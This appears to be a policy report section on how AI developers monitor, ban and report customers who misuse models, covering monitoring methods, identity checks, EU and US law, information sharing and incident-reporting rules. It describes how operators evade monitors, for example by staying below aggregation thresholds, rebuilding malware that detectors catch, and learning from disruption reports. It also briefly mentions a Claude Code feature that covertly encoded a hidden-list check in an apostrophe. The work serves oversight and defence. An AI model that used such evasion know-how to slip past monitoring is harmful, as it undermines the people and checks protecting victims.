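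An invented case shows what each method leaves visible. An operator uses 40 accounts on an AI model to prepare an attack on a water company's login server. An engineer at the company notices strange logins, pastes a log containing colleagues' names into the same model, and asks what is happening.

| Method | What the developer's staff can see about the engineer | What they can see about the operator |
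|---|---|---|
| Summaries of groups with at least 100 accounts | Nothing beyond a general topic, such as reading server logs | Much the same, since 40 accounts are too few |
| Staged access for reviewers | Nothing without a flag, then the log and the names | The text of the flagged accounts |
| Keyed codes without text | One account that mentioned the same server as 40 others | Forty accounts with the same code, but not their purpose |
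| 30 days of text, kept longer after a flag | After a mistaken flag, the names stay on file much longer | Text from the 30 days before the flag, and whatever follows |
| Private set intersection of payment cards | Whether the engineer's card is on another company's list | Any cards used at both companies |

The third row is the most awkward because the codes put the victim's engineer in the same cluster as the attackers. Anyone who read one message would see the mistake at once. Keeping less text protects the engineer from a curious reviewer but makes a wrongful accusation more likely.

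A developer could combine the methods by using keyed codes to find the cluster, then letting an approved reviewer read only the messages that mention the server. The developer would still have to keep the text for a while or ask the customer for it.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses two stronger technical protections. Confidential computing processes data inside protected hardware, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify what software that hardware is running. Customers would then have evidence beyond the company's word that only the approved monitor reads their text. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are difficult because a reviewer who can't read a conversation can't easily tell whether its author deserved a ban.

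### Identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would verify some new accounts through Persona, an identity-checking company. Okta reports that users have to supply a government-issued identity document and a live selfie. These checks make it harder to open another account after a ban, and a verified name is a much better lead for an investigator than a disposable email address.

But an honest user gives up a lot of privacy in an identity check. The check links their legal name and face to everything they later ask, and a breach would be serious because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. The check also excludes people without suitable documents and deters some, such as dissidents, who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

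A verified name also does not always identify the operator. If an attacker keeps a session that a victim has verified, as GTG-50020 did, the developer could hold the victim's passport and the attacker's prompts in the same file. A reseller could also pay someone to pass the check.

Some defences need less personal data. Okta recommends requiring people to sign up with a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. A passkey doesn't reveal the owner's name, but it makes mass registration much harder, and Okta hasn't seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud campaign that it tracks. Although Okta has a commercial interest in this advice, passkeys are a sensible first step against bots, and a developer could ask for passports only from customers who want access to its riskiest capabilities.

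### What European law allows

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 6 allows processing for "legitimate interests" if the individual's rights don't override them. The regulation's introductory recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples, so a developer has a sound starting point for justifying monitoring for abuse. Article 5 limits the company to data it needs for a stated purpose, and lets it keep them only as long as that purpose requires. A 30-day log with a written justification fits these rules more easily than a permanent one.

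Article 9 generally prohibits processing data about health, political opinions, religion and similar matters unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case against Meta that the prohibition covers a whole set of data if the company collects it in bulk and even one item is sensitive. A log of people's conversations almost certainly meets that test, so the developer would need another basis, such as explicit consent or a specific law. Article 9 also covers biometric data that identify a person, which would normally include a selfie that software matches to a passport.

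Article 10 restricts private records about criminal offences, and a file naming somebody as a hacker might fall under it.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an account might qualify for a freelancer whose income depends on it, while one blocked request probably wouldn't. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the company must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A decision may still count as solely automated if an employee just approves every flag. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself because lenders relied on it so heavily. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening several parts of the GDPR, including Article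 22.

A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, is relevant to the Claude Code marker. Its Article 5(3) requires consent before a company reads information stored on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. Claude Code had to read the destination to send requests, but it's much harder to argue that comparing the destination with a hidden list and encoding the result in an apostrophe was strictly necessary.

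The GDPR allows some disclosure to the authorities. Recital 50 treats reporting a possible crime to them, in individual cases, as a legitimate interest. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also allowed judicial authorities in one member state to demand data directly from providers in another, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so it is uncertain whether it applies to chatbots.

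### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access stored communications without authorisation, but section 2701 exempts access authorised by the company that provides the service. The Act leaves a developer largely free to search its own logs, although contracts and other laws may limit such searches. It also doesn't restrict automatic bans, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.

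The Act is stricter about what a provider may reveal to others, and it treats the contents of communications differently from records about an account:

| Disclosure | Contents | Account records |
|---|---|---|
| To another company | Only under an exception, such as the user's consent | Allowed |
| To the government, voluntarily | Only under an exception, such as a danger of death or serious injury | Only under an exception |
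| To the government, on demand | Usually a warrant | A subpoena for basic details, and a court order or warrant for the rest |

The basic details include the customer's name, session times, network address and means of payment. Anthropic similarly sorts the government requests it receives into content, other records and emergencies. Another exception in section 2702 allows disclosure necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. That exception fits distillation fairly well, since the developer is the victim, but it fits an attack on someone else's network less well.

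The rules for account records let a developer give a suspect's payment records to a competitor but generally bar it from volunteering them to the FBI. If the suspect is in Europe, the GDPR requires a legal basis for either disclosure.

The Act may not protect conversations with a model at all. It covers services that let users communicate and services that store or process data for the public. For the second kind, section 2702 doesn't protect contents that the provider is authorised to access for purposes other than storage or processing. If a developer's terms let it read conversations to investigate abuse or train models, those conversations might not be protected. Agreeing to more monitoring could therefore reduce customers' protection against disclosure.

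The Act also provides a way to keep one suspect's records without keeping everybody's. Under section 2703(f), the government can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90, while it seeks a warrant or court order. This works only if the request arrives before the developer would ordinarily delete the records.

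## Blocking, reporting and sharing evidence

Staff who suspect an account often have to decide how to respond before they know who is behind it. The right response depends on how sure they are, how much harm the operator could do, and how a mistake would affect an innocent customer.

### Seven responses

The confidence levels in this table are rough judgements, since the industry has no agreed standard.

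| Response | Confidence it needs | Cost if the customer is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Low | Staff read private work and keep it longer |
| Block one request | Low | The customer loses an answer |
| Ask for identification | Low to moderate | The customer gives up some privacy, or leaves |
| Restrict tools | Moderate | An agent stops partway through a job |
| Warn a possible victim | Moderate that an attack happened, whoever did it | The supposed victim spends hours looking for an intruder |
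| Ban a cluster | High, for every account in it | Many customers lose their work at once |
| Name a customer to the authorities | High, for both the harm and the identity | An innocent person may face an investigation |

As with reviews and suspensions, the confidence needed falls as the possible harm grows.

Tool restrictions work best on tools the developer hosts. If an operator's own software runs a network scanner, for example, the developer can't switch it off and can only stop the model from writing requests to use it.

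If a developer bans a whole cluster of linked accounts, a single false link could cause a group of innocent customers to lose their accounts. The developer can reduce this risk by banning only the strongly linked accounts and restricting the others until staff have examined them.

Developers can often warn victims long before anyone can name the attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write status reports that identified each victim and estimated how much money to take in a final payment they called the "kill". OpenAI banned the accounts but doesn't say whether it contacted the men.

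Such a warning can easily fail. If an intruder is reading a company's email, the intruder may see the warning first. People also have good reason to distrust a stranger who tells them they're the victim of a crime. Another group in the same OpenAI report posed as law firms and the FBI's complaint centre to defraud people who had already lost money to scams. A developer could send its warnings through the victim's bank or a national cybersecurity agency, which victims are more likely to trust.

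A developer needs less evidence to ban an account than to accuse the person behind it. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts, probably in China, that drafted paid consulting offers to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a company called Nimbus Hub Consulting. OpenAI acknowledged that the requests sometimes resembled ordinary recruitment, and concluded only that they indicated "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment". That seems enough to ban people who used a fake corporate identity, but it would be weak grounds for reporting a named person to the police.

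### Banning early or watching longer

Banning an account early stops the harm done through it but alerts the operator, who can then move to other accounts, change habits and wipe servers. If the developer watches for longer, it may find the operator's other accounts, more victims and signs of who is paying, but it also keeps providing the service used in the attack.

A simple calculation shows when watching does less harm. Suppose an operator who loses some accounts always continues from others, and the developer needs D days to find those. If the developer instead watches for d days before banning anyone, it has a chance q of finding every account and ending the operation. Banning at once leads to D days of harm. Watching first leads, on average, to

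d + (1 − q) × D

days of harm, which is less than D if d < q × D. If D is 30 and q is 0.5, watching for anything under 15 days does less harm than an immediate ban.

The calculation counts the same harm for each day an attack continues, which is wrong for many intrusions. A developer that sees an attack as fast as the ShinyHunters affiliates' three-hour cloud takeover should stop it at once. Distillation, at the other extreme, takes millions of exchanges and much of the harm falls on the developer itself, so a week of watching is easier to justify.

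In other cases, the malicious user keeps harming people while the developer gathers evidence. Judging by the romance scammers' own messages, which OpenAI couldn't verify, they may have been taking thousands of dollars a day. Watching them for ten more days could have cost victims tens of thousands of dollars, even if it protected more people later. A developer should at least set a deadline before it starts watching and warn anyone it can identify as a target.

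One compromise is to refuse harmful requests but leave the account open. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. If OpenAI had closed the account after the first request, it would probably never have seen that report. OpenAI doesn't say whether it left the account open deliberately. Even if the account stays open, a refusal can alert the operator.

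Another compromise is to ban accounts one by one as the investigation finds them, as Anthropic did during the ten days it spent mapping GTG-1002. This limits the harm, but the first ban may warn the operators while investigators are still looking for their other accounts. After banning the accounts linked to GTG-10007, Anthropic added monitoring to detect related activity. Such monitoring makes an early ban less risky, because the developer is more likely to recognise the operator's next account.

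### Work divided among several models

The Takaichi campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. Its status report mentioned a distinctive hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot beside memes attacking Takaichi. None of the memes appeared to come from OpenAI's models. The user's other reports described local copies of open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. If those claims are true, no developer has logs of the work done with those copies.

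Without the later report, OpenAI's records would have shown a harmful request, a refusal and nothing more. A developer that counted every such refusal as a prevented attack would overestimate how much harm it prevented. In this case the campaign had little effect. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had only a handful of views, and by the operators' own count the platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

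Someone writing a status report may also exaggerate to please a superior. The matching hashtag is good evidence that this campaign existed, but OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove many of the user's other claims, including that there were hundreds of staff and more than 100 tactics for harassing dissidents.

In another case, which OpenAI calls "No Bell", several companies probably held different parts of the evidence. The user wrote articles and social media posts that praised Russia and criticised Western countries' role in Africa. The user also asked ChatGPT for prompts to give Google's Gemini model, and had it alter an image that Gemini had apparently generated. That image became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya.

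| Company | Evidence it was likely to hold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Drafts, and Russian-language feedback that the user attributed to a manager |
| Google | The original image and the request for it |
| Meta | The Facebook pages and the locations of their administrators |

OpenAI began investigating only after Meta gave it a lead. The user might have looked like a prolific commentator with a manager from the drafts alone, but Meta could see pages that posed as African news outlets and had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. OpenAI doesn't mention any help from Google, whose records might have shown other images made for the same operation.

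### What developers share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, is the main body through which developers share information. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting misuse or testing models.

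The agreement defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them. This clearly covers a new jailbreak or a network of accounts built for distillation, but probably not an ordinary romance scam. Companies can still share information about scams directly, as Meta did with its lead on propaganda.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities. It credits the exchange with safety improvements but gives no figures. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to share information about distillation by Chinese companies. Outsiders can't tell how often a shared clue has led another company to ban an attacker.

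Privacy and antitrust law both limit this sharing. US privacy law generally lets a developer give another company account records but not the contents of conversations, so OpenAI could share an email address with Google more easily than a suspicious draft. Under antitrust law, competitors that agree to refuse the same customer may appear to be organising a boycott. The legal risk is lower if they share facts and each decides separately what to do.

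In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum asked the US Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law, especially for distillation, and on when information that companies volunteer to agencies could become public. The request reflects the interests of the Forum's members, but the legal uncertainty is real. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave American companies some protection, including an antitrust exemption, for sharing technical signs of an attack. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent system.

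Even when sharing is well protected, a list of malicious files quickly becomes outdated if the attacker can change the files automatically. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt whatever the products caught. A description of how an operator works may stay useful for longer than a list of files or addresses.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. Suppose one company wrongly bans a penetration tester and shares the flag, and two others ban the tester because of it. The tester loses access to three companies' models, and an outsider could mistake the three bans for independent confirmation. Companies should therefore record whether each flag came from their own evidence or somebody else's, and tell one another when they reverse a decision.

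### What banks report, and what happens to the reports

Banks face the same problem, and under the US Bank Secrecy Act they must file a suspicious-activity report when they suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve criminal money or have no apparent lawful purpose. A bank usually has 30 days to file after detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The report goes to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, which makes it available to investigators.

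The bank may not tell the people involved about the report. This ban on "tipping off" helps stop suspects from moving money or destroying evidence. The bank may still close the account, but it can't give the report as the reason. If investigators want to keep watching, they can ask the bank in writing to leave the account open. FinCEN's 2007 guidance says the request should state how long it lasts, initially up to six months, and that the bank decides whether to keep the account open.

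AI developers have no general equivalent. They can usually tell a customer why they closed an account, and they publish detailed reports on operations they have disrupted. These reports help defenders, but operators may also learn from them which mistakes led to their detection. AI developers also have no established procedure, like the bank's written request, for deciding with investigators whether to keep serving a suspect.

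Banks can also combine evidence from several institutions. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks that have registered with FinCEN share information about customers with each other to identify possible money laundering or terrorist financing. The law protects them from lawsuits for sharing it if they follow its rules, which include keeping the information secure. A bank that sees money arrive from a second bank and leave for a third can ask both what they know. They can discuss the transactions, but not whether anyone has filed a suspicious-activity report.

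A similar rule for AI would have let OpenAI ask Google about the No Bell image with much less legal risk. The rule would need strict limits, because a conversation with a model can reveal far more than a payment. Companies might start by sharing only an account identifier and the kind of harm they suspect, then ask for more if both find a match.

The evidence on large volumes of reports is mixed. Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023. In the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey, the typical bank that tracked responses heard back from investigators on only 4% of its reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of European reports further.

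These figures understate the value of the reports, because an investigator may search the database years later without telling the bank. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 72% of relevant staff at six federal law enforcement agencies used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018. Bank Secrecy Act reports also include routine reports of large cash transactions. Neither the survey estimate nor the earlier figures measure how many cases would have failed without the reports.

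Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) explains how more reporting can leave investigators with less useful information. If a regulator fines banks heavily for missing a crime but not for filing a useless report, banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything. Investigators then have trouble telling which customers the banks really suspect. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument against broad reporting duties for AI. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because they would have to file the reports, but the experience of banks partly supports it.

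A large archive of reports would also harm privacy more in AI than in banking. If a developer reported every flag, most of the reports could expose innocent people's conversations to the government. A developer could avoid much of this exposure by reporting confirmed attacks individually and sending only totals for the rest.

The banking comparison fails in other ways too. Banks must check who their customers are, monitor transactions and report suspicions, and the law protects them when they report. Most AI developers have no general duty to report customers who misuse their models, with a few exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, and they have less legal protection if they report voluntarily. A payment between two banks also leaves a record at each of them, whereas an operator can run an open-weight model without any company keeping a record. A bank can sometimes freeze stolen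 money, but a developer can't take back an exploit that its model has already written.

### Whether incident laws cover a customer's misuse

New laws require AI developers to report some incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

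Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident mainly concern control of the model itself: stolen model files that lead to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Customer misuse would usually have to qualify under the fourth, harm from a "catastrophic risk". That category covers only cases where the model materially contributed to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

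Harm on that scale counts only if the model also gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". In GTG-1002's campaign, people approved the move from one stage to the next. A similar attack that caused $2 billion in damage might therefore fall outside the law, depending on whether a court considered a few minutes of human approval to be meaningful oversight.

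New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law but allows less time to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Including reasonable belief makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives maximum penalties for large developers of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

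European rules cover much more. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, sets deadlines for developers that have signed it:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---:|
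| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The code defines "use" of a model to include use by others, so misuse by a customer can count. The first report must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events. A final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident and must analyse the cause, including the prompts that led to the harmful output.

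The code has a category for cyberattacks, but it gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own. The list of serious outcomes in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* has no separate entry for cybersecurity breaches, so a developer could argue that a break-in isn't reportable until it causes one of the listed harms.

Here is how the rules would probably apply to four events, assuming that each happened in the EU and involved a model that all three sets of rules cover:

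| Event | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acting alone breaks into a company and causes $2 billion in damage | Yes | Yes |
| The same attack, with a person approving each stage | Perhaps not | Yes |
| A hacktivist uses agents to steal 140,000 records that include people's political opinions | No | Probably |
| A customer asks for ransomware and the model refuses | No | No |

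The third event resembles one of GTG-50029's thefts, in which it stole from a platform for managing political campaigns. The event would probably count in the EU even without the category for cyberattacks, because data protection is a fundamental right there. In the fourth event, the developer would have to mention the refusal only if it was reasonably connected to a later serious incident.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the European Commission, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure developers, but it doesn't promise them immunity. In California, reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

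The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. Under the EU code, a tip from a competitor could start the five-day reporting period by making a developer aware that its model was involved in a break-in. A developer that kept few logs and discouraged such tips would learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report. Banks can't lawfully avoid reporting this way, because they have to monitor their customers' transactions.
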